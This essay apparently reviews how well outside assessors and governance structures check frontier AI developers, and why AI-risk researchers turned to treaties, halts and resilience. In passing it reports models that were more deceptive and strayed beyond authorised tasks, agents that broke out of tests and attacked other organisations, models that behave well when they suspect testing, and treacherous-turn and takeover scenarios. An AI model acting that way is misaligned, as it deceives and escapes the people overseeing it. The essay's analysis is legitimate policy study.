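METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows how much a company can share with an assessor without making it public. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

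METR was free to say that Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. This concern is reasonable, and it may be hardest to avoid on this subject, because good evidence about what speeds up AI research also helps anyone who wants to speed it up.

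METR explains that, for that assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The categories it announced in October are narrower, so later reports may reveal more. The terms have already improved in one respect, since Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but if Anthropic had vetoed the review, the public might never have known it existed.

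### Are the evaluators independent?

Gyges (2026) responded sharply to Amodei's comparison with banks in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR was not a meaningful check because it lacked independence and had too few staff, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR itself has disclosed that it works in a research centre shared with some AI company staff, and that some of its own staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, the kind of ties that might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

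The point about authority seems to me the hardest to answer, and METR's good conduct doesn't answer it.

A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, and they can order it to change what it does, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access at any time. METR's record on independence is better than Gyges's argument would suggest, since it has twice publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the company's risk reports. It also doesn't depend on fees from the companies it assesses. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

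Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks money from a common pool or from governments would be better, and that no standards for such work exist yet. Accenture is too large to need Anthropic's fee, but it may want to be hired again.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it matters how auditors are chosen and paid. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the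 limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

A similar scheme for AI would be harder to run, because a second team can repeat a chimney measurement more easily than a judgement about a model's motives. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that access is not enough without expert evaluators and tests that others can repeat.

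Government testers have more independence, but they too may need the company's permission. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its then-latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute in September 2026. The institute did test a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, before its release.

### Ownership as a check

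Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, a power that no evaluator has. Fortune described the arrangement in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026). Trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, and under the trust's original design, sitting trustees choose new ones.

The directors could stop a release by overruling or replacing the chief executive. They can inspect the company's records but must keep its secrets, so the public would probably learn little from them.

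On almost everything else, Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single share owned by a company of their own, and ordinary shareholders have almost no control. The co-founders lose this control once that company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they would keep the vote after doing so.

The trust protects Anthropic from investors who want faster releases. It offers less protection if the founders want to go faster, because the trust would have to oppose the people who built the company and control most other decisions. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

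OpenAI's history shows how difficult such opposition can be. In November 2023 the board of its nonprofit parent dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The episode suggests that a board needs the support of staff and investors as well as the legal right to act, though it is an imperfect test because the dispute was not about whether to release a particular model.

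### Do the checks change what companies do?

The clearest case of a company holding back a model is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that, according to OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal said the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

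So a company's own tests can lead it to shelve a release. But OpenAI made the decision itself, two months after it disclosed the Hugging Face breach, when another incident would have been especially embarrassing. It is hard to know whether the company would have done the same in a quieter year, or with a rival about to release something better. Outsiders also learn more easily about the models that companies hold back than about the doubts they overrule. And a company that shelves a release can still use the model internally.

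Outside scrutiny has had some effect too. A review that METR published in October 2026 found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and the company has widened the monitoring.

### Do voluntary checks survive competition?

The sceptical argument starts from the competitive pressures that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described. A check matters most when it sets a company back, for example by delaying a model. If AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, a company that holds a model back for two months gives its rivals time to lengthen their models' time horizons by a factor of almost 1.5. A company that accepts such a delay alone may lose customers, staff and investors to others that don't. Since it can change a voluntary check whenever it likes, it will be most tempted to do so when the check matters most.

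Dropping a check can also harm a company. Journalists and employees can notice when it breaks a published promise. A court might treat the promise as evidence of what a careful developer would have done, and the company can face penalties under a law such as SB 53 for ignoring its own framework. Customers may also avoid a supplier whose agents break into other people's computers.

The strength of these pressures depends on the sums involved. Suppose a two-month delay would cost a company $500 million, and releasing the model now carries a 5% chance of an accident. If an accident would cost the company $4 billion in fines, lawsuits and lost business, the expected loss is $200 million and the company does better to release now. At $12 billion, the expected loss is $600 million and it does better to wait. Outside assessors can push a company towards waiting by making it harder to hide what it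 knew. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, so neither liability nor damage to its reputation can make it bear all the losses from a much larger catastrophe.

Anthropic's framework is a good test of both arguments. In 2023 the company said it would pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it dropped the promise to stop regardless of what other developers did. Much like the sceptics, it reasoned that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The same revision introduced the regular risk reports that METR has since criticised. Those reports mainly require Anthropic to give up some privacy, whereas keeping the original promise could have left it behind its competitors.

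OpenAI's promise of access followed a similar course in only two months. Altman pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, so rivalry at first strengthened the commitment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the November agreements and the choice of assessors, but thought the agreements fell short of the pledge. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. By early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding, as reported in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

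Competition is one possible explanation, but OpenAI may instead have worried about security or wanted to try a smaller arrangement first. Disclosure worked to the extent that outsiders learned of the shortfall from the assessors within weeks, because Apollo Research had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work. But disclosure has not yet led to the shortfall being fixed. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

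## New arguments, changed beliefs or changed circumstances

In 2014 few of the people who worried about advanced AI worked on treaties, inspections or emergency planning. Many now do, and governments and companies have joined them. There are three possible explanations:

- **New arguments.** Someone added a premise or a step of reasoning that was missing in 2014.
- **Changed beliefs.** People kept the old arguments but changed a probability in them, such as the chance of a gradual takeoff.
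- **Changed circumstances.** Societal responses became more feasible, new evidence appeared, or different people joined the discussion.

One way to tell these explanations apart is to imagine sending a recent essay on AI governance to a researcher in 2014, with no news of the years between. If the essay changes the researcher's mind, it contains a new argument. If the researcher already knows the reasoning but thinks a gradual takeoff is unlikely, that belief would have to change. If the researcher agrees with everything but cannot imagine a government acting on it, circumstances would have to change. The explanations overlap because events such as the release of ChatGPT change both circumstances and beliefs.

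### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a system of inspections would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.20 (20 percentage points) in a gradual takeoff, but by only 0.02 in a fast one. Someone who gives a gradual takeoff a probability of 0.3 can calculate the expected reduction by weighting each figure by the probability of that kind of takeoff, as in the first row of the table.

| What changes | Calculation | Expected reduction in risk |
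|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.02 | 0.074 |
| Belief: the chance of a gradual takeoff rises to 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.02 | 0.146 |
| Argument: someone shows how inspections could reduce risk by 0.10 in a fast takeoff | 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.10 | 0.130 |
| Both | 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 | 0.170 |

These figures assume that governments adopt the inspections. If there is only a 10% chance of that, campaigning for them is worth at most 0.0074. If a public scare raises the chance to 50%, that maximum rises fivefold to 0.037, although nobody has changed their mind about AI.

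The changed belief alone adds 0.072 and the new argument alone adds 0.056, but together they add 0.096, less than their sum of 0.128, because an argument about fast takeoffs matters less to someone who no longer expects one. So even with perfect information, there would be no single correct way to divide the increase between the explanations.

Priorities also depend on the alternatives. Suppose people estimate that technical research would reduce the risk by 0.10 and inspections would reduce it by 0.074. If they become less confident in the research and lower their estimate for it to 0.05, inspections rank first, even though they are no more useful than before.

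### From one argument to several

*A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), which Tom Adamczewski wrote while at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, is the most direct study of how the reasoning changed. He identified three features of the argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*: a focus on aligning AI with human values, the assumption that AI abilities would jump suddenly, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe was likely.

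The assumption of a jump supports several other steps in the argument. Without a jump, a single AI would probably have rivals of similar strength, which would make a decisive strategic advantage harder to get. People could also learn from trial and error, and they would presumably see weaker AIs try to deceive them and fail before a stronger one succeeded in a treacherous turn.

Later writers dropped parts of this argument. Christiano and Grace no longer assumed a sudden jump but still saw alignment as the source of the danger, since AIs that spread gradually through the economy could push human values aside. Others described dangers that did not depend on alignment, such as misuse, war between great powers and the erosion of values through competition. Adamczewski noted that these arguments were less detailed and that the harms they described were rarely existential in scale.

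A decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap between the leading AI and its closest rival, whereas the gradual version of the argument, which drops the sudden jump in AI capability, needs only a gap between AIs and people. The gradual version then has to explain why people would not fix the problem while AIs were still weak. One commenter on Adamczewski's study replied that a fault can be obvious and still hard to fix, and that people may keep a slightly misaligned AI if it is useful enough.

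This seemingly new argument probably owes much to a changed belief. People who come to doubt that AI will have a fast takeoff have a reason to ask what could go wrong without one. They could have asked this in 2014, but the question seemed less urgent to those who expected a fast takeoff.

Another commenter suggested instead that the boundaries of the community had moved. Some people surely thought in 2010 that bad people would use AI for bad ends, but they were not part of the group that discussed AI risk. For example, if 20 of 100 researchers worry mainly about misuse and war, and they are joined by 100 newcomers of whom 60 have those worries, the share rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their mind.

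McAleese's rough count implies that most people working in non-technical AI safety in 2025 had joined since 2022. The discussion also reached new professions. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, of American national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired generals or admirals. Most respondents put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI.

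The same commenter doubted that the older and newer concerns were as separate as Adamczewski's account suggests. Early writers worried about whether an AI would keep its values while rewriting itself, a concern unrelated to sudden growth. Arms races are among the newer concerns, but states race partly because they expect a sudden gain for whoever comes first.

### How much the 2014 survey already contained

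A further test is to look for the later arguments in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey. Most of them are there in some form.

| Later argument | What the 2014 survey contained | What later writers added |
|---|---|---|
| People could lose control gradually | One of its two arguments for catastrophe | Why institutions might stop serving people they no longer need |
| Competition favours AIs with fewer scruples | A reason why a soft takeoff might be no safer | Critch's claim that this can happen whichever agents take part |
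| Races make developers take more risks | Races between states and between companies | A general account of structural risk |
| Governments can verify treaties | Shulman's AI inspectors, and the remark that large investments may be detectable | A detailed case for tracking chips |
| AIs can police one another | Three versions | Market rules, and experiments on how agents behave |
| Outsiders should check developers | Boards with the power to ban research | Assessors inside companies, with much less power |
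| Several protections are better than one | Sandberg's remark about combining approaches | Analysis of which protections fail together |
| Society should prepare to absorb harm | Very little | Plans and measures for societal resilience |

Some early arguments are surprisingly close to later ones. Sotala and Yampolskiy worried that AGIs might become better at changing people's values than people were at changing theirs, and might spread values that shifted power to AGIs. Kulveit and colleagues later included culture among the systems through which people could lose influence. Moravec expected more efficient robots to squeeze people out of existence unless governments intervened, and thought taxes could support the human population for a long time. Davidson later made a similar argument in reply to Kulveit and colleagues.

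Miller's account of corporate races also resembles later work on structural risk. Each developer reasons that if it does not take a risk, another may take it first, so they all take more risks as the number of developers grows.

The objections had also been made before. Sotala and Yampolskiy reported that the philosopher Daniel Dennett had called concern about AGI an "imprudent pastime" because it distracted people from more immediate threats. Gebru, Bender and their colleagues made much the same complaint in 2023.

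New arguments therefore explain less of the change than the amount of later writing might suggest. The clearest additions are the study of weaknesses that protections share, the case for controlling chips and most of the work on resilience. But early versions of an idea are easy to find once someone has developed it. A sentence in a long list of proposals also gives a government little to act on, and turning "states could inspect one another" into a workable plan may take as much thought as having the idea.

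The 2014 case for putting safe design first also had a gap that people could have noticed without any later discovery. A safe design does little if developers do not adopt it, and anyone could have said so then and argued for earlier work on institutions.

### What researchers say they believe

For their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked researchers directly whether their beliefs had changed. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 people in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Of these, 69% said that since their first year in the field they had become less confident in the "Superintelligence" scenario, in which a single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.

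Respondents compared their present views with their own earlier ones, so the arrival of newcomers with different views cannot alone explain this result. This makes it better evidence of changed beliefs than a comparison of the field in 2014 and 2020. It still relies on memory, and a person who joined in 2019 had little time to change their views.

Clarke and colleagues also warned that respondents might just have come to expect another catastrophe first, rather than becoming more sceptical of fast takeoff. Suppose a researcher thinks a hostile superintelligence has a 40% chance of taking over if no other disaster comes first. If the researcher later sees a 25% chance that a war or some other disaster will come first, the estimated chance of a takeover falls to 0.75 × 40% = 30%, even though the researcher's view of takeoff hasn't changed.

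Respondents also estimated how likely each of five scenarios was, assuming that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. The five were the "Superintelligence" scenario, the two parts of Christiano's story in *What failure looks like*, a war that AI made worse, and deliberate misuse. The median for each was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. On a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (complete certainty), respondents' median confidence in their answers was 2. By 2020, then, the "Superintelligence" scenario was no longer dominant, but researchers had not agreed on a replacement.

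The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* polled 59 people in February 2026 who were due to attend a meeting on existential risk. Respondents could pick up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. The most popular choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% picked technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14.

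The question was about extra resources, so these answers do not mean that respondents considered technical research unimportant. One said their answers mostly reflected which areas seemed neglected. The organisers had also chosen the participants and circulated reading beforehand. A critic in the comments estimated that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The organisers replied that many participants had probably formed their views, and perhaps answered the questions, before reading the material.

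The same poll gives some evidence that beliefs about speed affect priorities. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. This fits Dafoe's view that the less people expect a single, sudden superintelligence, the more they should invest in existing institutions. Among all respondents, 43 of 59 wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to take over, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. Safe design alone would not prevent this, because an AI that did exactly what a dictator wanted would make the problem worse.

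Beliefs also changed quickly outside the safety community. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey led by Katja Grace at AI Impacts, found that researchers expected human-level AI 13 to 48 years sooner, depending on the wording of the question, than a similar group had fourteen months earlier. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, again depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

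If the change in the average forecast can differ by 35 years depending on how a question is worded, people probably do not have settled estimates. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher, took part in the survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that the questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen. Grace answered that it was still worth knowing whether most AI researchers considered the risk a concern.

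Many of these researchers may not even have heard the new arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited. Although 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, a central thesis of Bostrom's 2014 book.

Field found two clusters of beliefs. People in one saw AI as a tool that its owners could always switch off, and people in the other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own. The first group knew less about AI safety research. Reading about it may make people more worried, but worried people also have more reason to read it. Either way, three quarters of a group can agree that catastrophe is a concern even if most of them don't know the standard argument for it, so events and public statements by well-known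 scientists may have persuaded more of them than the literature did.

### Resilience if AI is a normal technology

People with opposite beliefs about AI have also come to favor societal responses. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades while people stayed in control.

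Their main argument is based on separating three processes. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, and people and organisations adopt the products. Methods can improve suddenly, but the other two steps take time. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, until they redesigned their buildings and their workers' jobs around the motors. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. A sepsis prediction tool from the company Epic seemed accurate in the company's tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

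Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff. They also doubt that developers can make a model safe against misuse, because the model often has too little context to distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones. A request for a persuasive email, for example, may come from a marketing department or a criminal. They therefore argue that the main defences have to be outside the model, such as email filters and browsers that block fake websites. They expect the same defences to help against misaligned AI, which they consider a much more speculative danger. In their view, an AI that took instructions too literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

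In 2014, Sotala and Yampolskiy cited Bryson's argument that the dangers of AGI would be no worse than those of other technologies, and classed it among the reasons for doing nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor start from much the same belief but want a great deal of government action, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and money for research on risks. They add a positive programme for people who do not expect superintelligence.

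Their case has weakened since they published it. AI agents have broken out of tests and attacked other organisations, so a model can do harm before any customer adopts it. Models now often suspect they are in a test, so good behaviour in minor jobs is a less reliable guide to behaviour in important ones. Faster progress at companies such as Anthropic is less of a problem for their case, since they had already accepted that methods could improve quickly.

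In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan explained that their case for resilience against misuse does not depend on slow adoption. A criminal can use a new model at once, without first reorganising a company. The danger depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the model. Software that finds security flaws faster than any human has been freely available for years, and defenders used it to repair their systems. They conceded that such transitions were painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids could be at real risk from AI.

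This makes resilience attractive to people who expect much faster progress than they do. But defenders still have to act in time. If a model's abilities double while a hospital is approving a security budget, it may matter little that the model could have helped defenders more than attackers.

### A halt if alignment fails

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Sotala worked with in 2014, turned to societal responses for nearly the opposite reason. Its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024) called it "very unlikely" that alignment research would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI now put first an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood such systems far better and could keep them from reckless users. Its second priority was public communication, and its third was research.

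MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says the institute made the change because it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and, "relatively speaking", more hopeful about agreements between governments. The strategy update mentions that ChatGPT had made many groups more willing to discuss extinction. MIRI therefore cited both a changed belief about technical research and a changed political circumstance. It did not say that takeoff would be slower or that AI systems would keep one another in check.

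Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case to a wide audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow modern AI through training without understanding what goals it acquires, and that a superintelligence with even slightly wrong goals would kill everyone. They want governments to stop the race everywhere and to put even fairly small collections of advanced chips under international monitoring.

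Some of the premises that Sotala and Yampolskiy used against integration do not apply to a halt. They thought only safe AGIs could police other AGIs, but inspectors enforcing a halt would police companies and data centres. A halt also does not need takeoff to be gradual, if it begins before takeoff. However, it is closer to giving up AGI, which Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected for lack of a precedent. MIRI wants the halt to be very long but not necessarily permanent, which makes the historical record somewhat less discouraging.

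Kapoor and Narayanan oppose this kind of policy. They argue that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, that rivals can match the best models within months, and that governments would need ever more power over research as training became cheaper. The point about rivals is a stronger objection to limits on releasing models than to a worldwide halt to training, because rivals would have nothing new to match if nobody trained a better model. But even during a halt, researchers might discover how to train a dangerous model with fewer chips, and inspectors would then have to watch smaller and smaller computers.

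Yampolskiy has moved in the same direction as MIRI. Field cites his estimate of a 99% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. In *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), he argued that nobody has shown that superintelligence can be controlled, and that controlling it may never be possible. If it is never possible, the value learning that he and Sotala favoured for the long run in 2014 will not work, and the case for putting safe design first also fails.

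Sotala's later work is more relevant to resilience. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), he argued that an AI could cause a catastrophe without a decisive strategic advantage. It would need only a "major strategic advantage", enough to do catastrophic damage to society. This is a new argument because it makes the danger depend partly on how vulnerable society is, even if no AI can take over the world.

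### Different forecasts, partly shared policies

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, expects a fast takeoff but still hopes that alignment can succeed with more time. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicted that AI would begin to improve itself in a rapid loop within two to ten years, and would then overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the project's newer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify each other's compliance. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade-long slowdown spent working on alignment and spreading AI's power widely, during which the economy still roughly doubles every year.

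| | Is a fast takeoff likely? | Will safe design be ready in time? | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotala and Yampolskiy in 2014 | Possibly | Uncertain, but the best hope | Safe design, with some regulation |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | No | Control will come mostly from outside the model | Resilience |
| AI Futures Project | Yes | Only if governments slow AI down | A verified agreement between the United States and China |
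| MIRI | Yes, in Yudkowsky's view | Very unlikely | An international halt |

No single belief about AI explains why the last three rows all contain societal responses. The responses also conflict, since Narayanan and Kapoor want powerful AI to be widely available to defenders, including as open models, while a halt would keep the most powerful systems from everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that if they are wrong about superintelligence, open models would make it harder to control.

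Some measures would nevertheless be useful under any of these forecasts. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Kapoor and others from both sides published in the magazine Asterisk in November 2025, found that their policy priorities largely converged despite their disagreement about the long term. Kapoor and Narayanan later named transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers as policies that both sides support. If such a measure reduces risk by 0.05 in both kinds of takeoff, the expected reduction is 0.05 whatever probability anyone gives to each.

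Their agreement about the near future has not lasted as well. The joint article predicted that, until at least 2029, AI would keep failing at some routine tasks and would be unsuitable for work that demands very high reliability. A year later, Lifland and some of his colleagues expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027.

Critics can also accept a policy while rejecting the reasoning behind it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about what to do because AI is not normal. If attackers will soon have extraordinary abilities, it is even more important not to slow down the defenders.

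### Stated reasons and the order of events

People's explanations of why they changed their minds are useful evidence but may be incomplete. MIRI, Narayanan and Kapoor all write partly to persuade governments, so they have a reason to emphasise the arguments governments will find convincing. Adamczewski thought it was often unclear which argument motivated people who worked on AI risk.

Background beliefs may matter more than any stated argument. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that people disagree about whether AI will transform society largely because they hold different views of history and technological change. Someone who sees history as a series of accelerating breakthroughs will interpret the same AI results differently from someone who thinks of how slowly factories adopted electricity. They also mention that Geoffrey Hinton attributed his worry about extinction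 partly to being "mildly depressed".

Academic writing on extinction has also been slow to consider institutions. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers for *AI going rogue?* and found that few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They urged researchers to study how societies use AI instead of focusing on the worst imaginable outcome. But their search ended in September 2024 and used terms such as "existential risk" and "rogue AI", so it probably missed much of the governance literature.

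The order of events helps test the stated reasons. Bostrom's governance centre opened in 2015 and Dafoe published his research agenda in 2018, when most governments paid little attention to catastrophic risks from AI. This research began before ChatGPT, so new arguments, changed beliefs and the availability of donors better explain it. The main laws, summits and government institutes came after ChatGPT, when many of the arguments for them were already about ten years old, so changed circumstances are the more convincing explanation for them.

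Changing beliefs about takeoff can explain the interest in governance for only part of the period. By 2020, when that interest was growing, researchers had become less confident in the "Superintelligence" scenario. By late 2026 several forecasters had moved back towards a fast takeoff but had not lost interest in governments, even though in the invented example, lowering the chance of a gradual takeoff from 0.7 to 0.3 would roughly halve the value of inspections, from 0.146 to 0.074.

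The likely reason is that many people no longer treat the speed of takeoff as fixed. Inspectors achieve very little if they can only watch a fast takeoff, but a government that can stop one may prevent the catastrophe altogether. Christiano now expects AI to advance very rapidly, and he sees the shortage of time as a reason to want a pause.
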